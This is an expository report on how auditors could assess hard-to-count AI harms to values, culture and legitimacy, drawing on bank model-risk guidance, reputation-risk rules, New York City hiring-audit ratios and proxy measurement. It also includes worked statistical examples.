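# Auditing AI systems for harms that are hard to quantify

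## What an audit is, and why some harms are hard to count

An AI audit is a check in which an auditor compares an AI system, or the organisation that runs it, with stated standards and reports how well it meets them. Auditors in banking, insurance and hiring have long checked many kinds of models this way, relying on quantities such as money lost, the number of wrong predictions, and the share of applicants from each group who got an interview. Critics of AI also describe harms that aren't measured in such quantities. A chatbot may change what its users care about. Automated decisions may weaken a public body's claim to have the authority to make decisions. Text generators may erode the way a community writes and talks. These harms have no agreed unit of measurement, and it isn't obvious what an auditor could honestly conclude about them. The answer depends largely on what an audit requires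 and why these harms are hard to count.

### The parts of an audit

The International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far a set of criteria is met. Suppose a city housing office uses a language model to rank applications and draft the letters that explain refusals. The *subject* of the audit is the model, or the model together with the staff who sign the letters. The *criteria* are the requirements the auditor checks it against, such as a statute, a contract or the office's own policy. The *evidence* might be a sample of letters, a log of staff corrections or notes of interviews with applicants. The *conclusion* is the auditor's judgement after considering all the findings.

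Audit evidence does not have to be numerical. ISO defines objective evidence as any data that support the existence or truth of something, and an auditor may get it by observation, measurement, test or other means, as long as someone else could verify it.

The strict requirements apply to the criteria. *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (AUASB, 2017), the Australian standard-setter's text of an international standard (since replaced by a newer version), lists five properties of suitable criteria: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. Reliability means that different practitioners would get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. The text also excludes "vague descriptions of expectations or judgements of an individual's experiences". "The model should respect applicants' culture" would therefore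 fail. "Two fluent speakers of the applicant's language read each template and record any phrase they find demeaning, with reasons" is more likely to pass, though it still leaves a lot to the speakers' judgement. The standard allows qualitative or subjective subject matter, but being qualitative or subjective affects how precisely the subject matter can be judged and how persuasive the evidence will be.

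The remaining part is *assurance*, the auditor's stated degree of confidence in the conclusion. The *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025), written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) for checks on sustainability reports, describes two degrees. Reasonable assurance ends in a positive opinion. Limited assurance ends in a weaker, negative statement that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the report is materially wrong. The guide covers narrative disclosures as well as figures, on topics that include human rights and community relations. However, auditors must "determine" materiality (how much an error has to matter before it counts) for quantitative disclosures, but need only "consider" it for qualitative ones.

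Being hard to count doesn't automatically make a harm suitable for limited assurance. Under the AUASB text, a subject that is unfit for reasonable assurance is also unfit for limited assurance, and an auditor who can't find enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance for that reason.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four levels of assurance for audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The lowest is an audit that lasts a few weeks and accepts much of what the company says without checking it. The highest is continuous verification that would catch deliberate deception. The levels mostly reflect the auditor's access and effort, so an auditor with every file and model weight could still have a useless criterion for judging harm to culture.

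Brundage and colleagues use *evaluation* for any activity that measures, characterises or analyses a system or the organisation behind it. A test that finds the housing model cites the correct legal ground in 94% of letters is an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit when an independent person compares the 94% with a requirement. An *impact assessment* starts by identifying whom the system will affect in its particular setting, and how.

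In practice, people use these words interchangeably. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, therefore sorts the practices instead by how broad the question is, from open exploration to a single defined metric, and by how independent the assessor is. For example, *Impact Matters!* (2026) presents an audit method, but its interview questions for project teams cover which harms could result from their work and whether the system could affect fundamental human rights, which is closer to exploration than to checking. Exploration probably has to come first when nobody has yet specified the harm, and Bogen warns against pursuing specificity at the expense of broader inquiry.

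### Hazard, risk, harm and impact

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) borrows a chain of terms from safety engineering. A system has attributes, such as the rate at which the housing model misreads applications in Somali. A criterion sets the acceptable range for an attribute. A *hazard* exists when an attribute is outside that range, making harm possible. *Harm* is what then happens to someone, defined in a 2023 paper by Shelby and others as "adverse lived experiences resulting from a system's deployment and operation in the world". An error rate outside the acceptable range is a hazard, and a family that loses its place in the queue as a result has suffered harm. *Impact* is the broadest term and covers any effect on people, institutions or surroundings, welcome or not.

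*Risk* concerns what may yet happen. ISO defines it as the effect of uncertainty, good or bad, and notes that people often express it as a combination of consequences and likelihood. US bank guidance on models uses the word only for adverse financial consequences. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 AI scientists and officials, likewise describes risk assessment as assessing severity and likelihood.

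Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, draws on the legal scholar Julia Black to argue that some AI technologies present deep uncertainty instead of risk, because nobody can calculate the probability or the size of the harm. If Fry is right, an entry such as "medium risk to democracy" in a company's risk register may reflect little more than how worried its author was.

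### Harms to values, legitimacy and culture

A *harm to values* is a change in what people care about or how they judge, brought about in a way they would reject on reflection. The definition includes how the change happens because good teachers and novels change people's values too. Suppose someone brings every quarrel to a chatbot that always sides with the user. After a year, this person forgives less readily and would be dismayed to learn that the chatbot was the reason.

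A *harm to culture* is the erasure, distortion or flattening of a group's practices, language or self-understanding. For example, an image generator might draw every wedding with a white dress and a tiered cake, whichever country the user names. One such picture is a nuisance, but the pictures start to harm culture when they fill schoolbooks and advertisements.

A *harm to legitimacy* damages an institution's right to decide, or people's belief that it has that right. The right is called *normative legitimacy* and the belief *perceived legitimacy*, and one can rise while the other falls. Suppose the housing office can no longer explain why the model ranked one family above another, although the law entitles applicants to reasons. The office's normative legitimacy suffers even if no applicant notices. If the letters are also warm, fluent and wrong about the real grounds, applicants may trust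 the office more, and a survey would record an improvement. Conversely, a false rumour that "the algorithm decides everything" could destroy trust in an office that fully complies with the law. A survey can measure perceived legitimacy, but assessing normative legitimacy requires a legal or moral argument about what entitles the office to decide.

All three can be *diffuse*, meaning that the harm spreads over many people, or over an institution or a culture, often gradually and without a single identifiable loss. They are also hard to fit under the definition of harm as adverse lived experience, because the contented chatbot user and the reassured applicant aren't having one. These harms are troubling partly because the people concerned may never feel them.

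Taxonomies of AI harm have included some of these harms for years. The 2023 taxonomy by Shelby and others, as Rismani and colleagues summarise it, has five classes: allocative harm (lost money or opportunities), representational harm (the reproduction of unjust social hierarchies), poorer service for some groups, interpersonal harm, and social system harm, which includes cultural and political or civic harm. The AI Harm Framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (2023) separates tangible harms, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible ones, such as infringements of rights. *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety* (Kennedy and Vargas Campos, 2024) found that such lists roughly agree on seven classes, one of which is harm to human systems and institutions. Harms to culture and legitimacy therefore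 fit into these taxonomies. Harm to values fits less well. The closest category seems to be loss of agency, which Rismani and colleagues count among interpersonal harms.

One of the newer schemes, by Brundage and colleagues, has a category for "emergent social phenomena", such as addiction to AI systems and emotional dependence on them. These phenomena must connect directly to specific, identifiable systems, unlike structural risks, which come from the way AI reshapes whole environments and incentives. The distinction is sensible for auditors, who need a specific party to audit, but it can miss harms that many systems cause together. If a dozen chatbots and their imitators jointly make a dialect less distinctive, an audit of any one company may find little.

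### Constructs and proxies

Auditors need some terms from measurement theory to get from a category to evidence. A *construct* is something that they can't observe directly and have to infer, such as fairness or cultural representation. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for a construct. The collection of Rismani and colleagues includes steerability as a proxy for cultural representation. Steerability is how well a model can match its answers to a demographic group's perspectives when the prompt contains cues about the group.

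*Construct validity* is how well the proxy captures the construct. Steerability surely has some, but a model could reproduce a group's opinions on request and have no information about its jokes, manners or stories. Another measure in the collection, the HONEST score, is the share of a model's text completions that contain offensive language. Rismani and colleagues point out that it doesn't assess what users experience. Badly chosen proxies can also make things look better than they are. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) uses the example of greenwashing, in which a company with a poor environmental record reports good results on metrics it chose, when the right metrics would have shown worse ones.

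When no proxy seems good enough, assessors often grade the harm on an *ordinal scale*, such as low, medium and high. The grades have an order but no fixed distance between them, so assessors can't average a low and a high to get a medium, or work out how many lows equal a high.

### Five reasons a harm may resist counting

People who call a harm unquantifiable may mean any of five things, and the remedies differ.

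The harm may have no common unit. An auditor can count the families that the housing model wrongly ranked too low, and can count the dialect words that have dropped out of official letters, and still have no rate of exchange between them. More data won't supply one. What the auditor can do is report the two side by side, grade each on an ordinal scale, or pass the trade-off to someone with the authority to make it. (Whether to force everything into one number anyway is a live dispute.)

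People may also dispute what the construct means. *Measuring the right thing* raises this problem for fairness, where it is far from clear that statistical metrics suffice, and for safety, health and well-being. Kennedy and Vargas Campos show how much the setting matters. Schools tolerate more surveillance by legitimate authorities than the rest of society does, and more sharing of sensitive information with parents and staff, but they also value a space where learners can safely make mistakes. A tutoring system that reports every error to the teacher could count as ordinary schooling or as a betrayal, depending on which of these norms applies. A larger sample cannot settle that question, so the remedy is to debate the criterion before collecting any data, preferably with the people concerned, and to use methods that examine what an output means to them (thick evaluation). The AUASB text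 gives this some support, since it says an engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the report's intended users helped to select the criteria, though those users may not be the people affected.

A missing baseline is a different problem. Suppose students' essays sound more alike in 2026 than they did in 2020. The cause may be chatbots, new examination rules, or chance differences in which essays people kept. It is hard to tell which, because nobody can observe 2026 without chatbots. Better research design does help here, through randomised experiments, staged releases, and comparisons with texts saved before the system came out.

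Diffuse and cumulative effects escape ordinary tests because they are so small in each case. Say a chatbot moves the share of users who approve of some practice from 50% to 51%. With the usual settings (5% significance, 80% power) an experiment needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.50\times0.50+0.51\times0.49)}{0.01^2}\approx 39{,}000$$

people in each group to detect the shift. Across 100 million users, the same shift means a net one million changed minds. Reading single outputs won't reveal it either. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) makes the case that existing audits assume an auditor can specify a harm outside real interaction, while some severe harms emerge only through prolonged use. Large samples, long follow-up and records of real use are the obvious remedies, and they are expensive.

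Finally, measuring may change behaviour. Brundage and colleagues list Goodhart's law among the problems for AI auditing. It holds that once a metric becomes a target for compliance, people optimise for the metric and lose sight of the outcome behind it. If a regulator scores the housing letters for politeness, the office will produce polite letters. Survey respondents react too, and someone who must report every month whether a chatbot has altered their values will start watching for it. Auditors can guard against this by using several proxies at once, records created for other purposes, and tests that developers can't see in advance. The *Singapore Consensus* calls for evaluation materials to stay secure for the same reason.

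These differences separate harms that have not yet been measured from harms that cannot be. If a baseline is missing or the effect is thinly scattered, the harm is usually of the first kind, and someone with enough money, access and time could measure it better, at least in future systems. A missing unit or a disputed meaning can make a harm unmeasurable in a stronger sense, because no amount of data will produce a single figure that everyone has to accept. Even then, parts of the harm may be countable.

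It is easy to confuse a harm that hasn't been measured with one that can't be. The review by Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures from 257 papers and assigned 205 of them to social system harm. All 205 concerned information loss or environmental damage, and none covered cultural, socio-economic, or political and civic harm. This doesn't prove that those harms can't be measured, because the search covered computing research, mostly from 2017 to 2023, and political scientists have surveyed trust in institutions for decades. Two other findings are more of a problem for auditors. Only 213 of the 791 measures, about 27%, came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, so an auditor who has a number will often have no standard to judge it by. The reviewers also found no case in which anyone had empirically traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced.

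## How banks, insurers and employers classify and test model risk

A bank that uses a model to make loans finds out fairly soon how good the model was, because it can see which borrowers defaulted and how much each default cost. People who check bank models therefore have a standard for interpreting the number and a later event to compare it with, which most of the measures in Rismani and colleagues' collection lacked. Insurers and employers have weaker versions of both. Much of the language of AI auditing comes from these industries, and US bank supervisors have described the method in the most detail.

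The current US guidance on model risk for banks is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), usually called SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It replaced guidance from 2011. According to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a paper from a consultancy that sells model-risk services, the 2011 text prompted similar guidance around the world.

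### What counts as a model, and as model risk

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method or system that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. For example, a formula that turns an applicant's income, debts and payment history into a probability of default is a model. The definition excludes arithmetic in a spreadsheet and software that follows fixed rules without such theory. CRA thinks the wording may also exclude some common machine-learning techniques, such as the clustering methods banks use to group customers.

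The 2026 guidance's definition of a model covers only systems that produce "quantitative estimates", which can leave out systems whose harms are hard to count. If a lender scores applicants with one system and writes refusal letters with another, the score is a quantitative estimate but the letter isn't, so a demeaning or misleading letter falls outside the definition however many people receive it. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) had a similar limit. A model's inputs could consist entirely of expert judgement, provided the output was a number. But the two agencies added in a footnote that banks should also put more qualitative approaches through a rigorous control process. The 2026 guidance contains only a general remark that a bank's own risk management should guide the controls on tools outside its scope.

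The definition of model risk changed more. In 2011 the agencies defined it as the potential for "adverse consequences" from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs, and gave financial loss, poor business and strategic decisions, and damage to the bank's reputation as examples. Since April 2026 it has been defined as the potential for "adverse financial consequences associated with models". The introduction to the new guidance lists losses, errors in financial statements and flawed risk-management decisions, all of which are financial matters.

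If a scoring model wrongly turns down a thousand creditworthy people in one district, the interest the bank loses is a model risk under both definitions. A damaging newspaper story counted in 2011 but now counts only if it costs the bank money. The applicants' own losses, such as a house they can't buy or a business they never start, were missing from the 2011 examples too, which all describe harm to the bank. A broad reading of "adverse consequences" could have included those losses, but the new definition no longer allows that reading. Still, the narrowing probably removed less protection for the public than the change of wording suggests.

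CRA objects to the new wording because of the risk to the bank itself. Failures in fair lending or in controls against money laundering often cause legal trouble first and financial trouble later, so CRA argues that banks still need to weigh both. This is sensible advice, but a bank following it would consider harm to outsiders only when someone sues, fines the bank or moves their money elsewhere, and a customer whose values have shifted without their noticing won't do any of these.

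### Deciding which models matter

A large bank has too many models to examine all of them closely. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies describe four factors that affect a model's risk.

*Inherent risk* comes from the model itself: how complex it is, how many assumptions it needs, how critical they are, and how good its data are. *Exposure* is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, which the bank can measure, for example, by the size of the portfolio. *Purpose* is what the model is for and how important that job is, and the agencies call it a qualitative consideration. They generally see more risk in a model that helps a bank meet regulatory requirements than in one that doesn't. *Use* is the fourth factor. Even a sound and accurate model is risky if people apply it to something it wasn't built for.

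A model's exposure and purpose together determine its *materiality*, which is how much it matters and so how closely the bank should examine it. For example, a bank might have a simple default formula that covers $20 billion of mortgages, a neural network that decides which customers get an email about savings accounts, and a small model that calculates a figure the bank must report to its regulator. The neural network has the highest inherent risk because it is the most complex, but it is the least material. The mortgage formula is material because of its exposure, and the reporting model because of its purpose. The bank might only record that the neural network exists, monitor its performance, and note what would make it material later.

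The agencies give no formula or weights for combining a model's exposure with its purpose, and no dollar threshold at which it becomes material. In practice, a bank sorts its models into tiers, which form an ordinal scale, and must be able to defend the boundaries between them. This stage of the method is less numerical than people who contrast it with "soft" AI assessments might expect.

It measures a model's importance to the bank, though. A free chatbot that answers ten million questions a month about debt has no portfolio, so on exposure alone it could rank below the mortgage formula or even the email model. Counting the people it reaches instead would be easy, and human rights assessors do something similar when they grade severity. CRA goes a little way toward this by recommending that a bank's model inventory record the populations each model affects.

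The agencies also ask banks to consider model risk in aggregate, because several models may depend on the same assumption or data and fail at the same time. But each bank's assessment covers only its own models, so it would miss harms that several lenders' models cause together.

### Effective challenge

The agencies call the human part of the process *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get things changed. The challengers need the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation for somebody to act on their findings. The 2011 text listed slightly different conditions: incentives, competence and influence. It linked incentives to pay, company culture and separation from the developers. In 2026 the agencies put less weight on structure, saying that the quality of validation depends more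 on the rigour of the review than on how the bank organises its risk function.

Effective challenge does not require numerical measurement. A linguist who knows the applicants' language and has the authority to stop a letter template could provide such a challenge. This inexpensive practice may be the most useful one to borrow from banking for harms to culture or values.

One weakness that does carry over is uneven challenge from a model's users. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that users are less likely to question a result that favours them, and may even conclude that model risk is low simply because the outcomes look good for the institution. The people who work with a model every day will therefore challenge it least when its errors make money for the institution at the expense of outsiders. The outsiders would challenge it, but a refused applicant has no standing in the bank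 and usually can't see the model.

### Validation, with a back-test worked through

*Validation* checks whether a model performs as expected. It normally takes place before first use, and the agencies divide it into three parts. For *conceptual soundness*, reviewers assess whether the model's design, assumptions, data and judgements make sense. They may compare the model with others or study which inputs drive its results. *Outcomes analysis* compares the model's outputs with what later happened. *Ongoing monitoring* checks whether the model still works as products, clients and markets change. The 2011 guidance called for a review at least once a year, but the 2026 text sets no fixed interval.

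Back-testing is the best-known form of outcomes analysis. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) describes it as comparing forecasts with actual outcomes over a period that the developers did not use to build the model.

Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 loans a 2% chance of default within a year. The bank should expect 200 defaults. At the end of the year it counts 260. If the loans default independently of one another, the standard deviation of the count is

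$$\sqrt{10{,}000\times0.02\times0.98}=14,$$

so the result is 60/14, or about 4.3 standard deviations, above the forecast. A correct model would produce a miss that large well under once in ten thousand tries. If each default costs $8,000, the 60 extra ones cost $480,000. The bank now has a finding with a size and a price, and the agencies' guidance gives it the options of adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model.

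Most of the confidence in that finding comes from the word "independently". Borrowers lose their jobs in the same recessions. If every pair of loans has a small correlation $\rho$ in whether they default, the standard deviation becomes

$$\sqrt{np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}.$$

With $\rho$ at only 0.001, the standard deviation is about 46 instead of 14. The same 260 defaults are then 1.3 standard deviations above the forecast, and defaults would exceed a correct model's forecast by at least that much roughly one year in ten. A validator can't tell from the number of defaults which assumption is right and has to use other evidence, such as earlier downturns. Two competent validators could disagree. The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote in 2011 that statistical tests often cannot clearly reject a false hypothesis or confirm a true one, and that any single test is rarely enough.

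Another limit of the back-test is that it covers only the loans the bank made. If the model wrongly rejects a good borrower, there is no repayment record to reveal the mistake. The bank could detect these mistakes by lending to a random sample of people the model would reject, but that costs money. So even in banking's best case, errors that hurt outsiders are harder to detect than errors that hurt the bank.

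To run an outcomes analysis on a harm to values or culture, an auditor needs an output that serves as a forecast, an observable outcome and a tolerance set in advance. A conversation with a chatbot isn't a forecast, but an auditor can sometimes construct one. The housing office from the earlier example could predict that tribunals will overturn 3% of its refusals, count the reversals a year later, and treat anything above 4% as a failure. This analysis would give some evidence of whether the office decides correctly, but not of whether it is entitled to leave the ranking to a model. The count would also miss applicants who trusted a misleading letter and never appealed.

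Bank supervisors also say what a bank should do when it can't test a model. The Federal Reserve's 2011 letter gives missing data and unobservable prices as cases where a bank can't use the main validation tools. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, fully inform senior management of them, and take mitigating steps such as restricting the model's use or relying on other approaches. The 2026 guidance has a similar passage for models that a bank uses before validation is complete. The lack of a measurement doesn't count as evidence of low risk in either case. That is a better precedent for unquantified harms than back-testing is, although the supervisors were presumably thinking of assets like bonds that rarely trade.

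### Judgement, enforcement and the gap for generative AI

In their 2026 guidance, the agencies write that model development is "not purely a technical exercise" and involves significant subjectivity throughout a model's life. Validators document qualitative judgements when they assess conceptual soundness. Where a model's design relies heavily on expert judgement, the agencies suggest using quantitative outcomes analysis to test that judgement. Experts can use their judgement freely because loan defaults will later show whether they were right, but someone who judges that a chatbot flattens a dialect can't expect a similar check.

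The agencies state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They may still act over violations of law, or over unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor model risk management. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

They also left out generative AI, which produces new content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps by itself. They explain in a footnote that these are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers older statistical models and other kinds of AI. The excluded systems are the most likely to affect how people write, what they value and whom they trust, but for the reasons above, the guidance would have caught few of these effects anyway.

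The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that told national banks about the agencies' guidance, also announced that a request for information on model risk would follow "in the near future", with particular attention to generative and agentic AI. In July, CRA still described the request as planned. It does not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

Citing six unnamed people, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in October that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks (*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*). On 4 November the OCC published a framework for its own examiners (OCC, 2026). Following an executive order, the OCC calls AI "Super Intelligence" throughout, but the framework covers ordinary uses such as credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service.

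Under this framework, a bank may classify a system by the potential consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. Under SR 26-2, the simple agent might not have counted as a model. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists reversibility and the impact on customers among the factors a bank could consider. It also describes monitoring for rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as for average performance.

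This comes closer to what an auditor of diffuse harms would want. A bank could give a debt-advice chatbot a high classification for its effects on customers, even if no portfolio is involved. But the framework creates no new expectations for banks, as Morrison Foerster point out. Examiners are also not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, so they have to fit their findings into an existing category such as credit, compliance or operational risk. None of these easily covers a gradual shift in customers' views towards a chatbot's idea of how much money a good life requires.

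Other countries start from a wider definition. According to CRA, Canada's supervisor treats essentially any algorithm that turns data into an output as a model in its Guideline E-23, including AI that nobody can readily explain. The UK's SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, reorganizes the ideas of the 2011 US guidance into five principles and treats model risk as a separate discipline. CRA reports that both countries are explicitly adding AI to their model-risk guidance. A Canadian bank would therefore probably have to list a letter-writing system in its inventory, while a US bank following SR 26-2 would not. An auditor needs that listing to examine the system, though it doesn't provide a way to test it.

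### Why US supervisors dropped reputation risk

US bank supervisors treated reputation as a category of risk for three decades, though nobody could measure it well. The OCC included it among nine kinds of risk when it reorganised its examinations in 1995. The Federal Reserve announced on 23 June 2025 that reputational risk would no longer be part of its bank examinations, according to a notice on its 2011 letter. Since 9 June 2026, a joint rule has barred the OCC and the FDIC from criticising or acting against a bank on the basis of reputation risk, and from pressing banks to drop customers over their political or religious views or over lawful but disfavoured business. The rule constrains only the two agencies, and banks may still manage their reputations as they like.

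The rule defines reputation risk, roughly, as the danger that the public will think badly of a bank for reasons not clearly and directly related to its financial or operational condition. The OCC and FDIC explain why they dropped reputation risk in the Federal Register (2026).

1. Supervisors can't measure reputation risk. They know of no objective and reliable method, and they have not been able to predict how the public will react to what a bank does.
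2. Without a clear standard, examiners fall back on their own views, which makes supervision inconsistent and lets in political bias.
3. Most things that could hurt a bank's reputation also reach it as credit, market or operational risk, and examiners cover those already.
4. Reputation ratings add nothing to supervisors' ability to foresee which banks will fail.
5. Examining for reputation takes staff away from more serious risks, and it leads banks to give up profitable and lawful customers.
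6. Therefore the agencies should stop doing it.

Only the fourth premise is backed by data. OCC examiners had been giving banks a reputation rating as part of a wider risk assessment. These ratings did not predict bank failure after the agency controlled for CAMELS, the standard supervisory score for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The ratings for fundamental financial risks did predict failure under the same test. The agencies also found that formal demands for correction that mentioned reputation risk did not predict failure.

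This is a fair test of a narrow question. But CAMELS includes an examiner's view of management, so news of a scandal may already have lowered that score, in which case a separate reputation rating would add nothing even if the scandal mattered. Successful supervision would also hide the effect, because a bank that fixed a problem after examiners flagged it would survive. The agencies also argue that they have never seen reputation act as the main driver of a bank's unsafe condition. Some commenters cited the bank failures of spring 2023 as counterexamples. The agencies answered that depositors had lost confidence in those banks' finances, and that the rule's definition deliberately excludes that kind of lost confidence. This answer is consistent, but it means the definition excludes the cases in which loss of public confidence did the most damage.

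Another reply is that the statistics, even if correct, measure only bank failure, which harms the bank, its depositors and the insurance fund. They don't measure the harm a healthy bank does to the public. A lender could raise its earnings by using a chatbot that talks confused customers out of complaints they are entitled to make. Ratings might have tracked this kind of conduct perfectly and still not predicted any bank failures. Several commenters in the Federal Register came close to making this objection. One described reputation risk as a tool for intervening early when a pattern of discriminatory or predatory practices was developing, and others feared that removing it would weaken the deterrent. The agencies replied that the laws against such practices remain and that they will continue to enforce them.

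That reply covers only illegal harms, and most harmful changes in values or culture are probably legal. But reputation was never a good proxy for public harm. It reflects only what the public notices and dislikes, so it misses harms that people don't feel, and a bank can lose its good reputation by serving an unpopular customer who harms nobody. People who want supervisors to protect the public would do better to ask for a duty to examine public harm directly than for the return of the old reputation risk category. The idea would be familiar to the OCC, whose legal mandate already includes fair access to financial services and fair treatment of customers.

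The agencies themselves relied on unmeasured harms. One commenter had warned that dropping reputation risk would damage the banking system, political institutions and elections. The agencies judged that the "harm to their public legitimacy" from taking sides in contentious debates would be greater. That judgement may well have been right, but they gave no measurement of either harm and had no common unit for comparing them. They did defend the judgement publicly and give their reasons.

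By the agencies' account, examiners with no agreed criterion reached inconsistent conclusions that sometimes reflected their personal views. The same could happen to AI auditors who rate a model's "cultural risk" without saying what counts as cultural risk. Commenters proposed clearer standards, but the agencies rejected the idea, partly because nobody had offered a workable method and partly because they saw no link to banks' finances. AI auditors could still set clearer standards, and the second objection doesn't apply to audits that aren't about banks' finances.

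### Audits built on one ratio

Hiring audits, by contrast, rely on a single measure. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Under the city's rules, the auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most selected group.

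Say a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 36 of 150 women for interview. Then

$$\frac{36/150}{60/200}=\frac{0.24}{0.30}=0.80.$$

The city's law sets no pass mark. People usually compare the ratio with the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, under which a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. This tool narrowly passes. If it had selected one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.78 and it would have failed.

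With groups this small, the ratio is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.56 to 1.14, so the data are consistent with a tool that strongly disfavours women and with one that slightly favours them. If every count were 100 times larger, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation for the gap, but a reader who saw only the ratio couldn't tell, because it would still be 0.80.

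The impact ratio can also rise without helping anyone. If the employer interviews 45 men instead of 60 and the same 36 women, the men's selection rate falls to 0.225, women become the most selected group, and the ratio rises to 0.94. An average can also hide a low selection rate within a group. Suppose the tool selects 34 of the 100 women under 40 but only 2 of the 50 older women. With 60 men interviewed, the ratio for sex is still 0.80, and because the city's audit does not cover age, nobody has to report that only 4% of the older women were selected.

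Many tools produce a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Those shares can be similar even when an employer who interviews only the top twentieth of applicants selects one group at a much higher rate than another.

Compliance appears to have been low. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because an employer may decide that its tool doesn't influence decisions enough to be covered, and outsiders can't check. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed people working in the new audit market. They concluded that the law had failed to establish an effective regime, partly because it left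 key terms unclear and auditors struggled to get data. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The city had received only two complaints in about two years, but candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool if they don't know it ranked them low.

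Colorado has tried a broader approach in insurance. A 2021 statute forbids insurers to use outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and several other characteristics. The state's Division of Insurance first wrote governance rules, which have applied to life insurers since November 2023 and to car and health insurers since October 2025. Like bank supervisors, the Division expects insurers to document how they oversee their models, keep an inventory of them and report to it. A separate rule for life insurance, drafted in September 2023 and still a draft in 2025, would add a numerical test. Because insurers rarely know applicants' race, they would estimate it from names and addresses, then compare approval rates and premiums across groups. They would have to investigate further if approval rates differed by at least five percentage points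 and the difference was statistically significant.

The choice of measure matters here too. If an insurer approves 90% of white applicants and 86% of Black applicants, the gap is four percentage points and the draft would require nothing more. But the insurer also refuses 10% of white applicants and 14% of Black applicants, so it turns Black applicants away 40% more often. Both descriptions are correct, and someone had to choose between them and set the threshold before any calculation could start.

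Ratios are still useful. They take little effort to compute, different auditors will get the same answer from the same data, and a ratio of 0.4 in a large sample is a good reason to investigate. By the standard for suitable criteria in the AUASB text, they do very well on reliability and understandability but badly on completeness. The hiring tool that scored 0.80 may be choosing people for a trait that has nothing to do with the job. It may reward one way of speaking, so that candidates from elsewhere learn to hide how they normally talk, and it can do that to men and women at equal rates. If most employers in a city buy the same tool, the same people may be rejected by all of them, while each employer publishes an acceptable ratio. A candidate who asks why a machine should decide this at all won't find an answer in the published summary, because the law only required the auditor to compare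 rates.

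## Benchmarks and proxy measures of culture and values

An auditor can calculate an impact ratio just by counting who got an interview, but no similar count shows how well a chatbot represents Nigeria or how far it narrows people's ideas. Researchers therefore use proxies. The arithmetic is usually easy, so most disputes are about whether a proxy measures what it is meant to measure.

### How to build a proxy

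*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) treats the evaluation of generative AI as social-science measurement. It starts from the background concept, which is everything people might mean by a word such as "demeaning". Researchers narrow this to an explicit definition and choose *indicators*, the observable things they will count. They then build instruments, such as instructions for annotators and a rule for adding up scores, apply them to a sample of outputs, and check whether the resulting numbers measure what they should.

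Suppose an auditor wants to measure how demeaning the housing office's letters are to applicants. Following an example from Wallach and colleagues, the auditor might choose certain groups, such as disabled people and people over 40, and score each letter by counting the phrases that liken them to animals, objects or diseases. The annotators could be sociolinguists, members of the groups or cheaper crowdworkers, and the choice may change the score. A disabled reader might object that this definition misses letters calling a disabled applicant "inspirational". Better training for the annotators won't fix that, because they are already applying the definition correctly.

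Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often go straight from a vague idea to a test set. The definition of that idea then exists only in the annotation rules or the code, where the people affected have little chance to dispute it.

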